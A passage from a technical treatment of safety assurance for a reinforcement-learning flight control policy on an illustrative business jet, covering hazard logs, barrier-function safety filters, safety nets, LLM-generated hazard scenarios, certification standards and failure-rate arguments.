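Neumark switched the sensor and actuator effects on separately and in combination. For the policy with memory, adding all of them to the linear aerodynamic model raised the error from 7.1% to 9.5%. Moving to the nonlinear model then lowered it to 8.9%. The sensors and actuators therefore caused the whole loss of accuracy.

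The policy with memory passed narrowly, with control activity 2% below the limit. In another test, Neumark found that sensor noise alone typically changed this measure by 1.8% from run to run, so a second flight could fail. The comparison with the linear controller is also less decisive than it appears in the table, because Neumark deliberately did not tune that controller for the elevator's speed limit.

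The error measure also leaves out the sensor's bias of 0.23 degrees, because it uses the measured pitch. For a target that swings smoothly by 5 degrees either way, that bias could add as much as 7 percentage points to the true error.

Neumark tested only one combination of speed, weight and altitude, where the Citation's behaviour is nearly linear. The close match between the two aerodynamic models is unsurprising there and gives little information about a stall. Neumark did not test gusts or turbulence, and recommends further tests near the stall. Dally and van Kampen expected to fly their SAC controller on the Delft research aircraft later, but *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* used a different method, which learns during flight.

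The jet's team can allow for a measured error by tightening its pass criteria. If flight data show that the simulator underestimates height loss by up to 15%, a recovery with 300 metres available should pass only if the simulated loss is below 300 × 0.85, or 255 metres. This correction is justified only for the kinds of upset covered by the flight data, and few teams will have data from deep stalls and spins.

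### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated range, including those between test points. If one unit calculates 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation through all the layers gives limits on the network's output, such as an elevator command.

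The limits can be much wider than the true range. If two units both output the same x and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but treating the two outputs as independent gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges tightens the limits but increases the number of cases to check. Splitting the range of each of the jet's nine inputs in two produces 512 cases, and splitting each in four produces 262,144.

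A proof about one command over a limited range of inputs is realistic for a small frozen network such as the jet's. The team might prove, for instance, that small changes in the measurements never reverse the elevator command near level flight. Proving that the jet recovers is much harder, because the calculation must also include the aircraft's motion. A ten-second recovery has 1,000 control steps, and the uncertainty can grow at each one. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that verification methods scale poorly and typically require a simplified version of the policy. A proof of recovery would also depend on the aerodynamic model, as a simulated test does.

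A proof about the network alone cannot make up for information missing from its inputs. The jet's policy can receive the same inputs in a nose-low stall and in an ordinary descent, so a proof that it always commands nose-down elevator for those inputs would also prove that it gives the wrong command in the descent.

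## Writing the hazard log and assigning safeguards

By the end of the simulation work, the jet's team has four failure conditions, a table of component faults, a set of unsafe control actions and a folder of failed simulator runs. Many of these describe the same danger. For example, "recovery fails near the ground", "the policy withholds nose-down elevator in a stall" and a failed run from a nose-low stall may all describe one problem. The hazard log combines them into one list, where each danger appears once and has someone responsible for it. The numbers for the jet are still illustrative.

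The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, requires a hazard log in any contract that invokes it. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition. Thacker's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) lists the log's minimum contents: the hazard, the accidents it could cause, the risk ratings, the safeguards considered and chosen, proof that the risk fell, the status, and who accepted the remaining risk. An optional task adds the cause, the software version and the person who must act.

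A business jet team is not required to follow MIL-STD-882E, a military standard, but it can use the standard's hazard log fields. It should not use the severity scale, because MIL-STD-882E classes one death or a loss above $10 million as catastrophic, while the FAA's catastrophic class starts at two deaths.

### A completed entry for FC-3

| Field | What it records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent number and a short title | HL-12: policy holds nose-up elevator after a stall |
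| Flight context | Mode, aircraft state and flight phase | Recovery mode on, wing stalled, nose below the horizon; worst below 1,000 m |
| Hazard | The dangerous state of the aircraft | Stalled flight (H-1), then descent too close to the ground (H-2) |
| Failure condition | The effect on the function, from the FHA | FC-3: recovery that fails or worsens the upset |
| Causes | Every known cause, numbered | C1: the policy receives neither angle of attack nor airspeed. C2: recovery mode aims for zero pitch. C3: training contained no stalls. C4: the pitch sensor reads low. |
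| Severity | The worst credible effect | Catastrophic |
| Safeguard | The measures chosen | A conventional stall-recovery law flies until the angle of attack is below 12 degrees; the policy gains an angle-of-attack input and retrains with stalls |
| Requirement | A statement that a test can prove false | Within 3 seconds of a button press in a stall, the angle of attack falls below 12 degrees, and it does not exceed 15 again |
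| Evidence | Results, with the versions that produced them | Policy 3.2 in simulator 5.1 failed in 46 of 50 nose-low stalls; no tests of the safeguard yet |
| Owner | One person | Head of flight controls |
| Status | Where the work stands | Open; recovery button disabled on test flights |

Thacker recommends describing a hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome. For HL-12, the source is stalled flight, the mechanism is nose-up elevator that keeps the wing stalled, and the outcome is the jet hitting the ground.

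By contrast, an entry that reads "neural network fails" gives neither a command nor a state of the aircraft, so a tester cannot reproduce the failure. The team cannot rate its severity either, because that depends on how the function fails and in which phase of flight. The entry could also lead an engineer to choose the wrong safeguard, such as a checksum on the weights, and mark the problem as solved, although every weight in HL-12 is exactly what training produced.

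### Merging duplicates and separating causes

Two findings belong in one entry if the same controller gives the same wrong command in the same context and the command leads to the same hazard. The unsafe control action UCA-1, in which the policy does not command nose-down elevator in a stall, therefore belongs in HL-12 with the failed simulator runs. The entry keeps both original references so that a reviewer can trace its sources.

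The attitude-hold function can also keep the nose up through a stall, and the missing angle-of-attack input is again a cause. This hazard needs its own entry because the pilot has not asked for a recovery and the failure condition is an undetected erroneous command (FC-2). The team keeps the causes in a separate numbered list and links both entries to the missing input (C1). When someone adds an angle-of-attack sensor, the team can use the links to find every entry the change affects.

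Treating each cause as a hazard would also understate the risk. If the log split FC-3 into five entries, one per cause, and each owner showed that their entry met the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the failure condition could still occur at 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Duplicate entries cause the opposite error, because the team counts the same probability twice. They also let someone correct a fault under one name and leave it open under another.

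The team can close an entry only after dealing with every cause. Adding an angle-of-attack input removes cause C1, but a policy that still aims for zero pitch may continue to raise the nose. The team also keeps rejected safeguards in the log, with the reasons for rejecting them. For example, it might decide against blocking the recovery button during stalls because a false stall signal would disable the button in other upsets. A new engineer should be able to find that reason before proposing the same safeguard.

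### Assumptions and reopened entries

Several ratings depend on assumptions, such as the crew taking over within three seconds or upsets occurring once in a million flight hours. Each assumption needs its own number, an owner, a planned check and links to the entries that rely on it. If crews take five seconds in a simulator trial, the team can reopen the linked entries without rereading the whole log.

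Retraining the policy reopens any log entry whose evidence depends on it. The Department of Defense ties what it calls event risk to a specified configuration of hardware and software. For the jet, that configuration includes the policy's weights, and retraining can change all of them. Suppose HL-12 closes after tests of policy 4.0, and the team then retrains to reduce an elevator oscillation. HL-12 reopens for policy 4.1, even though nobody changed the stall cases, because the new weights may fail at recoveries that worked before. An entry about the wiring of the "RECOVERY" light can stay closed because its evidence does not depend on the policy. Every test result should include the policy's checksum, the simulator version and the aircraft configuration, so that the team can quickly tell which entries to reopen.

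A change to the aircraft can invalidate evidence even if the policy stays the same. If new wingtips lower the stalling angle from 15 degrees to 13, the requirement in HL-12 needs rewriting. AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life Cycle Risk* quotes the military standard's list of changes to consider once a system is in service, which includes hardware, software, interfaces, users, missions and accident data. Under the standard, risk managers should learn of these changes, for example by taking part in configuration control. The jet's list should also include corrections to the simulator, because the policy could fail tests it had passed once the stalled tail is modelled more accurately.

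### Matching safeguards to causes

A safeguard is useful only against the causes it can affect.

| Safeguard | Causes it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | States missing from training; safety needs missing from the reward | Missing inputs; most hardware faults |
| Narrower design domain | Policy errors in states the aircraft can avoid | Upsets that carry the aircraft outside the domain |
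| Command limits | Sudden jumps, such as those from corrupted data | Steady commands in the wrong direction |
| Out-of-range detection | Inputs unlike those in training | Wrong commands from familiar inputs |
| Backup controller | Policy errors of any kind, once something detects them | Faults in shared sensors and actuators |
| Run-time assurance | Commands that would break a stated limit | Limits nobody stated; wrong measurements; states already past the limit |

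Most of these safeguards do little to reduce the risk from HL-12. Retraining alone cannot make up for the missing inputs, and excluding stalls from the design domain does not stop the pilot from pressing the button during a stall. The command limit only delays full nose-up elevator by a second. The XQ-58A's limiters similarly failed to guard against sequences of permitted commands.

An out-of-range detector needs angle of attack as an input, and so does the policy. The policy's nine inputs don't include it, and a detector that receives only those nine will classify a nose-low stall as an ordinary descent.

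The backup law in HL-12 covers all four causes because it uses neither the policy nor the pitch sensor. It applies nose-down elevator while the measured angle of attack is too high. It therefore depends on the angle-of-attack sensor, stall detection, and an elevator that still works in the wing's wake. Each dependency also needs a log entry.

### A filter for angle of attack

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) divides run-time assurance into filtering, switching and latched designs. A filter makes small changes to a command to keep the aircraft within its limits. A switching design flies a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control, while a latched design keeps control until the aircraft meets a stated condition. The paper is an introduction to these methods and cites a standard practice that ASTM International published the same year.

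The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the edge and grows with h. Far inside the region, h may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all.

For a simplified version, suppose a controller could command the rate of change of the angle of attack directly. Let h be the limit minus the angle, so that dh/dt is the negative of the rate, and let α(h) be k times h. The condition becomes

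rate ≤ k(limit − angle)

With k = 2 per second and a limit of 15 degrees, the filter allows up to 2 × (15 − 12) = 6 degrees a second at an angle of 12 degrees. If the policy commands 4 degrees a second, the command passes unchanged, and if it commands 10, the filter reduces it to 6. At 14 degrees the maximum is 2 degrees a second, and at 15 it is zero. A larger k lets the aircraft approach the limit faster, while a smaller k makes the filter interfere with a greater number of ordinary manoeuvres.

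At 20 degrees, the same formula requires −10 degrees a second. If the elevator has lost much of its effect in the stalled wing's wake and can produce only −4 degrees a second, no available command satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues require their monitor to alert the pilot when it cannot find a safe command, but in a stall at 600 metres this hands the problem back to a pilot who has just asked for help.

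Even an aircraft that could produce the required rate might stay stalled. If it follows the formula exactly, the excess of its angle of attack over the 15-degree limit shrinks in proportion to exp(−2t). An excess of 5 degrees falls to 0.7 after one second, but the angle never drops below 15 degrees, and in the earlier example of hysteresis the airflow reattached only below 12. Lowering the limit to 10 degrees would bring the angle from 20 to 12 in 0.8 seconds, but would require an initial rate of −20 degrees a second.

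A barrier function guarantees that an aircraft starting inside the safe region stays there, provided the model is accurate and the controls are strong enough. This makes the filter a good safeguard for the jet's attitude hold, where it can stop the policy from causing a stall. Recovery mode often starts outside the region, so it needs a latched backup that applies as much nose-down elevator as is safe until the angle of attack falls below 12 degrees. The team must test that backup in stalls, just as it tests the policy.

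#### Limited controls and wrong measurements

The simplified filter also ignores the delay between moving the elevator and changing the angle of attack. Suppose the angle is 12 degrees and rising at the permitted 6 degrees a second, and the elevator can reduce that rate by only 4 degrees a second every second. Stopping the rise takes 1.5 seconds, during which the angle grows by 4.5 degrees to 16.5, past the stall angle. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the safe region more narrowly, as the states from which the available controls can keep the aircraft within its limits. Their example of a state outside this region is a wingman that is still at a permitted distance from the lead aircraft but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

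*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) builds the limits of four control surfaces into its filter. The simulated test deliberately commanded angles of attack up to about 22 degrees, above the limit of just under 14. Without the filter, the aircraft reached 23.6 degrees. The simulation used a linear model of pitching motion and left out most other dynamics, so it tests protection against reaching the limit, but the jet's team can learn little from it about flight after a stall.

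*Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) compared a filter on an aggressive controller with conservative tuning, which reduces tracking performance even where there is no danger. The command was 15 degrees, above an artificial limit of 10 degrees. The study reports that the filter enforced the limit without hurting performance well inside it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies barrier functions to a real aircraft, the VISTA F-16, one of the two types considered for Have Leash.

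All such filters depend on knowing the aircraft's state. If the jet's angle-of-attack sensor reads 2 degrees low, a 15-degree limit allows a true angle of 17 degrees. Robust filters lower the limit to allow for the largest expected error, here to 13 degrees, which sacrifices some usable lift. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), which concerns small drones with poor satellite navigation, also considers filtering the observations instead of the commands. For the jet, this would mean correcting or rejecting a suspect measurement before the policy uses it.

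### Hazards that safeguards add

Suppose the jet is on approach, 60 metres above the ground, and its angle-of-attack sensor sticks at 20 degrees when the true angle is 8 degrees. The filter requires a pitch rate of −10 degrees per second and lowers the nose, which is close to what MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The filter was added as a safeguard, but it has created a catastrophic failure condition that a single sensor can cause. The filter therefore needs independent sensors and its own entry in the functional hazard assessment.

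False interventions can be frequent even when every sensor works. The software checks the limit 100 times a second, or 360,000 times an hour. If noise causes a false alarm in one check out of a million, the filter intervenes wrongly about once every three hours. Waiting for ten violations in a row removes many brief alarms, but it delays a genuine intervention by about a tenth of a second, and a sensor stuck at a reading beyond the limit would still trigger a false one. Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to set the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections.

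Repeated switching is a problem for designs that hand control back and forth. If the jet's backup takes over above 15 degrees and returns control below 15, half a degree of sensor noise could switch controllers many times a second. The backup lowers the elevator, the policy raises it again, and the stall continues. Keeping the backup in control until the angle falls below 12 degrees stops the switching. It also keeps the nose down longer, and a jet sinking at 22 metres a second loses at least 22 metres of height in each extra second.

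The appendix to the Have Leash analysis suggests further entries for the jet:

- **Late correction.** The filter's calculation overruns its time slot, and the correction arrives after the aircraft has passed the limit.
- **Switching on past the limit.** The crew turns the filter off, flies beyond the limit and turns it on again, which causes an abrupt command.
- **Missing policy output.** Hobbs and colleagues have the monitor reuse the network's last command if the network stops sending any. On the jet, repeating the last change of surface angle would drive the elevator to its stop, so the filter must hold the elevator still instead.
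- **False confidence.** The pilot expects the filter to prevent dangers that it does not monitor.

Safeguards can conflict. A system that prevents ground collisions may need a hard pull-up that the angle-of-attack filter restricts. The Department of Defense warns that safeguards optimised for one discipline may create hazards in others. The log should therefore link each added hazard to the safeguard that causes it, so that engineers review both when they change or remove the safeguard.

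### Safety nets for neural networks

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, examine a safeguard that corrects a network's known errors one by one. They train a network to reproduce a table that gives the right answer for every point on a grid. They then run the network on every grid point and, wherever it is wrong, store the right answer in a smaller table. In use, the software checks the smaller table first and consults the network only if it finds no entry. The combination always agrees with the original table at the grid points.

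The study applied this to simplified versions of two collision-avoidance systems. One advises pilots to turn and the other to climb or descend.

| System | Grid points | Network correct | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

On a workstation processor, an answer took 20 microseconds for the horizontal system and 46 for the vertical one, far below the one second available. Christensen and colleagues report a large saving when they compare the sizes of their safety nets with the size of a table-based version of the full collision-avoidance system, which takes at least 4 GiB. But the simplified systems have far fewer states than the full one. A plain table for them needs only one byte per grid point to store the number of an advisory. It would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for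 the vertical one, less than the safety nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues propose more compact storage that would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and caution that their sizes do not predict those of a certified product.

No table of correct elevator commands exists for the jet's policy. With ten values for each of nine inputs, such a table would have a billion points, and someone would have to determine the right command at each. The guarantee also covers only the grid points, and the software rounds every real state to the nearest one. Rounding may be acceptable for an advisory such as "climb", but it could make an elevator command jump as the jet crosses from one grid cell to the next.

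The jet's team could still use part of the idea by storing the regions where the policy failed in simulation and switching to the backup controller in those regions. This would correct the failures the team has found, but it would not guarantee anything about the states between them.

### Incident reports and language models

Incident reports can add circumstances that engineers have not thought of. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. A report of ice, darkness and several alerts at once might prompt the jet's team to ask whether a crew in that position would notice a failed recovery. The number of reports does not show how often such events happen, because people choose what to report. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety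 Analysis of Aviation Systems*, note that catastrophic events are under-represented because the reports tend to describe events that someone noticed and survived.

The researchers used these reports to test whether language models could propose hazard scenarios. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a declared emergency, and the model lists contributing factors and briefly describes how those factors led to it. The software also finds similar real reports for the analyst to check. The researchers sampled 10,000 reports, removed those without an outcome and kept 1,993 for testing. They compared three small models from 2024, with and without example reports in the prompt and with and without extra training. Each of the 12 configurations generated 200 scenarios.

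An output was invalid if it broke the required format, used a category that did not exist or described the wrong outcome. The lowest failure rate was 4%, from Llama with no examples in the prompt and no extra training. The researchers preferred the same model with three examples because its factors were closer to those in real reports, although its failure rate was 13%. Extra training often made the results worse, and it raised Llama's failure rate without examples from 4% to 97%.

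The realism measure was the share of factors that a scenario did not have in common with the nearest test report, so lower scores were better. Two events with ten factors each and six in common would score 1 − 6/14, or 0.57. The preferred configuration averaged 0.54, compared with 0.80 without examples. Its score was significantly better than random choice but no better than older methods that only select factors. In a hybrid version, one of the older methods chose the factors and the language model wrote the account. This removed the invalid factor lists and made the quality of the accounts more consistent.

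Similarity to past reports seems poorly suited to testing a tool that should find new hazards. A scenario in which a learned policy mistakes a stall for a descent could score badly because nobody has reported one. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual scenario can still be plausible, but they did not ask experts to rate the results. The validity check also does not test whether the account matches the factors. In the paper's own sample record, the factors list a failed flight control computer during a climb, while the account describes a slat warning on approach.

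The hybrid's plausibility score counts which combinations of causes have occurred with the chosen outcome, but not how often, so it is not a probability. The paper presents two formulas for the score as equivalent, but they give 1.5 and 0.67 for its own two-cause example.

Mascia and colleagues leave it to qualified analysts to review each scenario, rate its severity and decide whether it enters the hazard log. For the jet, the analyst would also have to add the policy's command and the inputs behind it, which matter most for testing but aren't covered by the reports' categories. A generated scenario about ice at night could become a new flight context in HL-12 once a tester has flown the policy through it. Until then, the analyst should mark it in the log as an untested suggestion.

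## Using the hazard log as certification evidence

In certification, a regulator decides whether an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules, based on evidence from the applicant. HL-12, the invented jet's log entry on nose-up elevator after a stall, can't serve as evidence yet because its last recorded result is 46 failures in 50 nose-low stalls. Suppose the team has since added the angle-of-attack input and the conventional stall-recovery law, retrained the policy as version 4.0, and flown 3,000 new simulated recoveries without a failure. All numbers for the jet are illustrative.

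### FC-3 from severity class to safety argument

HL-12 belongs to FC-3, in which a recovery fails or worsens the upset. The team rated FC-3 catastrophic. That rating limits how often FC-3 may occur and sets the development assurance level, which is the rigour with which the team must develop the function. The levels are A for catastrophic conditions, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no effect on safety.

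Pai explains that the software standards deliberately avoid failure rates and rely on a disciplined process to find and correct errors. The severity class sets both the development assurance level and the numerical target, but the process does not measure a failure rate, so level A does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours.

The team then writes requirements that a test can prove false. HL-12 already has one. Within 3 seconds of a button press in a stall, the angle of attack must fall below 12 degrees, and it must not exceed 15 degrees again. FC-3 also covers upsets without a stall, so it needs a second requirement, that recovery fails in at most one upset in 1,000. Verification checks whether the jet meets these requirements, and validation checks whether they are the right ones. A jet sinking at 22 metres a second loses 66 metres in the permitted 3 seconds and still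 has to pull out of its dive. The team therefore has to show that a 3-second limit is short enough at 300 metres, the lowest height in the design domain.

Civil practice allows a lower assurance level for one part of a design if a second, independent part would also have to fail for the hazard to occur. For a catastrophic condition, one of the two can stay at level A while the other drops to C. In a stall, the conventional recovery law could be the level A part, but it only reduces the angle of attack. The policy still rolls the jet upright and pulls it out of the dive, and a wrong command in either phase could cause the crash by itself. The policy therefore stays at level A unless the team adds an independent safeguard for those phases too.

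A safety argument connects the evidence to a claim about the aircraft. For FC-3, the claim is that recovery mode is acceptably safe within its design domain. This claim depends on several smaller claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important ways recovery can fail | FHA, FMEA, STPA and simulator searches | Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete |
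| Recovery fails at most once in 1,000 upsets | 3,000 fresh recoveries without a failure | Simulator error; no allowance left for hardware |
| Upsets that need recovery occur once in a million flight hours | Service records of similar aircraft | Those aircraft had no learned controller |
| No single failure defeats recovery | Separate sensors for the policy and the backup law | Ice or a shared software error could affect both |
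| The flight computer runs the policy the team tested | Software verification; checksum of the weights | The flight computer may round numbers differently |

The second row would fail a careful review, because 3,000 successes use up the whole budget for FC-3 and leave nothing for hardware failures.

### Three standards and a trained policy

Industry normally does this work with SAE International's ARP4754B and ARP4761A, both issued in December 2023, and DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in December 2011. Regulators accept the methods in these documents as a way to comply with the rules, although the documents are not law.

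ARP4754B covers aircraft and system development, from functions to requirements to checks on the finished design. It assumes that engineers turn each requirement into a design. For the jet, they turn the requirement into a reward and a set of training flights, and an algorithm produces the design. ARP4754B has no test for whether a reward expresses a requirement, so a reward that ignores height could pass through the process with complete documentation.

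ARP4761A describes the safety assessment, including the functional hazard assessment and fault trees. According to Pai, its fault trees assign failure rates only to hardware and leave out errors in conventional software. Such a fault tree for FC-3 would contain the sensors, computer and actuators, but not a wrong command that the policy issues while the hardware is working. If upsets occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour and the hardware fails in one recovery out of 2,000, the tree gives a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. If the policy also fails in every stall, and stalls are 5% of upsets, the true rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 50 times the target.

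Under DO-178C, which covers software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure how much of the code their tests execute. Both checks lose most of their value for a neural network. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on a planned machine-learning standard, notes that nobody can trace a machine-produced detailed design directly to functional needs. The code that evaluates the jet's network is a few loops of multiplication and addition. A single control step in level cruise can execute nearly all of it, so the tests can reach full coverage without putting the jet in a stall.

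In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) tried to use the planned standard together with DO-178C. They assumed level C for their network, which estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters. They found it unclear how the model's requirements should relate to the software's high-level requirements, and proposed treating the two as the same.

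They also couldn't specify the right output for each input, so they set statistical requirements, such as an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. An average can hide dangerous errors. Suppose an estimator on a 10-tonne helicopter is wrong by 2,000 kilograms on one flight in ten and by 100 kilograms on the others. Its average error is 290 kilograms, which meets the 300-kilogram limit.

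Two of their methods would suit the jet. The first requires the installed network to reproduce the trained network's output bit for bit, which would remove the rounding problem from the jet's safety argument. The second stores the weights as data, separate from the code, so engineers can retrain the model without redoing the code's documents, though retraining would still reopen HL-12.

### The rules in October 2026

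No regulator has yet adopted a general method for certifying a policy like the jet's. EASA has gone furthest, sorting AI systems by their relationship to the human user. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The jet's recovery mode would probably be level 2, since the pilot starts it, watches it and can disconnect it. These levels are separate from the development assurance levels, so a level 2 system can still have catastrophic failure conditions.

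Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives guidance for levels 1 and 2. It is not a regulation, but EASA applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules don't cover. In June 2026, EASA released a draft, Proposed Issue 3, and opened it to comment for ten weeks. The draft adds reinforcement learning and level 3 systems.

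In a separate rulemaking process, EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the proposal as technical guidance on trustworthiness, in line with the European Union's AI Act. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said it was planned for 2026.

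The planned industry standard, called ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, is still a draft. EUROCAE had earlier aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and expected to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists a target of 31 December 2026. The published standard will be voluntary, and regulators will still have to decide whether to accept it.

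Its first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stay fixed in service. It will also cover nothing above level C. The jet's policy stays fixed in service, but it was trained with reinforcement learning and needs level A. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and a report on the gaps is due in June 2027.

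A team might try to avoid the restriction by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the first policy's commands. The copy would count as a supervised model, but the "correct" answers in its training data would include the first policy's nose-up elevator commands in stalls. The copy would also still need level A.

The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap sets out the agency's own work and places no duties on applicants. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance to adapt the existing standards.

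| Document | Status | Binding? | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published, March 2024 | Only through special conditions on a project | Not covered |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft, June 2026 | No | Covered |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Comments closed, March 2026 | No | Predates EASA's draft guidance on it |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft, due December 2026 | No | Left to Issue 2 |
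| FAA roadmap | Published, 2024 | No | No specific method |

The draft standard excludes online learning and levels A and B. EASA has not adopted an AI rule for either, and the FAA roadmap gives no method of compliance. A team that wanted to certify the jet now would have to agree the requirements with the regulator case by case, and should do so before training the final policy.

### Permission to fly a test

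A learned controller can fly without being certified for passengers. In the United States, the FAA can issue an experimental certificate for research flights, and European authorities can issue a permit to fly. Both restrict, for example, where the aircraft may fly and who may be on board. Armed forces approve flights of their own aircraft under their own rules.

Flight-test approval can rely on safeguards that passenger service lacks. The jet's team could fly the policy at 8,000 metres in clear weather, exclude stalls from the test plan, and have a trained safety pilot ready to disconnect the policy. The team would mainly need to show that the pilot can recover from any command the policy gives. For certification, the team must also consider an ordinary crew flying at night, in icing conditions, 60 metres above the ground.

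The XQ-58A's flight in 2023 and the online-learning flights on a Citation II show that engineers can test reinforcement-learning controllers in the air, but the flights are not precedents for certification. Test results can support a certification claim if they come from the same policy and aircraft configuration as the one being certified. Until HL-12 closes, the team keeps the recovery button disabled on test flights, so those flights provide no evidence about recovery.

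### Should a policy have a failure rate?

Engineers disagree about whether a learned model should have a failure probability. Pai (2023) raised the question in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, while the committee was drafting its standard.

Engineers conventionally treat software as having no failure rate, because it doesn't wear out and an error in it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. They try to find and correct the errors, with more rigour at higher assurance levels, without estimating a probability for those that remain. A frozen policy is software in this sense too. But engineers can usually correct an error in hand-written code without disturbing the rest, whereas a learned model typically enters service with a known share of wrong outputs, and nobody has identified many of the inputs that cause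 them.

In its presentation, the committee treats a deployed model like any other software, as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performing above a threshold and accepting some errors. These two positions are compatible only if "correct" means "wrong no more often than the threshold allows". Under that definition, a jet policy that failed in one upset out of 2,000 would be correct.

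Pai's 2025 paper works through how to set such a threshold, using the network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and separate software confirms the sign if at least 6 contain a detection. The system therefore misses the sign when the network fails on 7 or more. If p is the probability of failing on one image, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

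P = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that fails on one image in ten can therefore meet a target of two missed signs in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else in view could pass for a no-entry sign. It covers only cases where a sign is present, so it leaves out false alarms. Pai also calculates that measuring the network's error rate closely enough requires at least 26,393 independent test images.

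The weakest assumption is that the images are independent. The images show the same sign a fraction of a second apart, so fog or a dirty lens could spoil all 12. In the extreme case, where the network detects the sign in every image or in none, a 10% failure rate per image means missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says the calculation only sets requirements. Testers must still check the system against those requirements, including the direct one on missed signs, using realistic, correlated images. This defence is reasonable, but it brings back much of the testing that the calculation would have avoided. To support a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence without relying on the formula, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign with no misses.

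The formula does not help with the jet's commands. If the policy raises the nose in a stall at one step, it will probably do so again at the next, a hundredth of a second later, so a vote among 12 steps would usually give the same wrong command. Pai leaves models that output continuous values, such as elevator commands, to future work. The jet's team is right to count whole recoveries instead.

I think the jet needs both the development rigour and a measured failure rate, because each covers errors that the other misses. Even with both, the remaining failures can be unacceptable when the rate is within budget. Suppose the policy meets its budget by failing in only one upset out of 2,000, but every failure is a spin to the right with ice on the wing. Every aircraft of that type has the same fault, and in a severe winter the fleet could meet those conditions far more often than average. The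 log should therefore have an entry for that spin.

### AMLAS-RL on a wheeled vehicle

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to build the safety argument during development. They adapted an existing method, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Their example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle, not an aircraft.

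In the first stage, scoping, the team describes the system and its surroundings and sets safety requirements. On at least 60% of missions, the vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

**2. Safety requirements for the policy.** The team translates the system's requirements into requirements for the learned part. This can take a lot of work for image recognition, but here the policy controls all of the vehicle's motion, so the requirements stay the same. The team also notes which requirements conflict with reaching the goal quickly.

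**3. Data management.** This stage produces datasets in supervised learning, but in AMLAS-RL it produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate verification team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they work.

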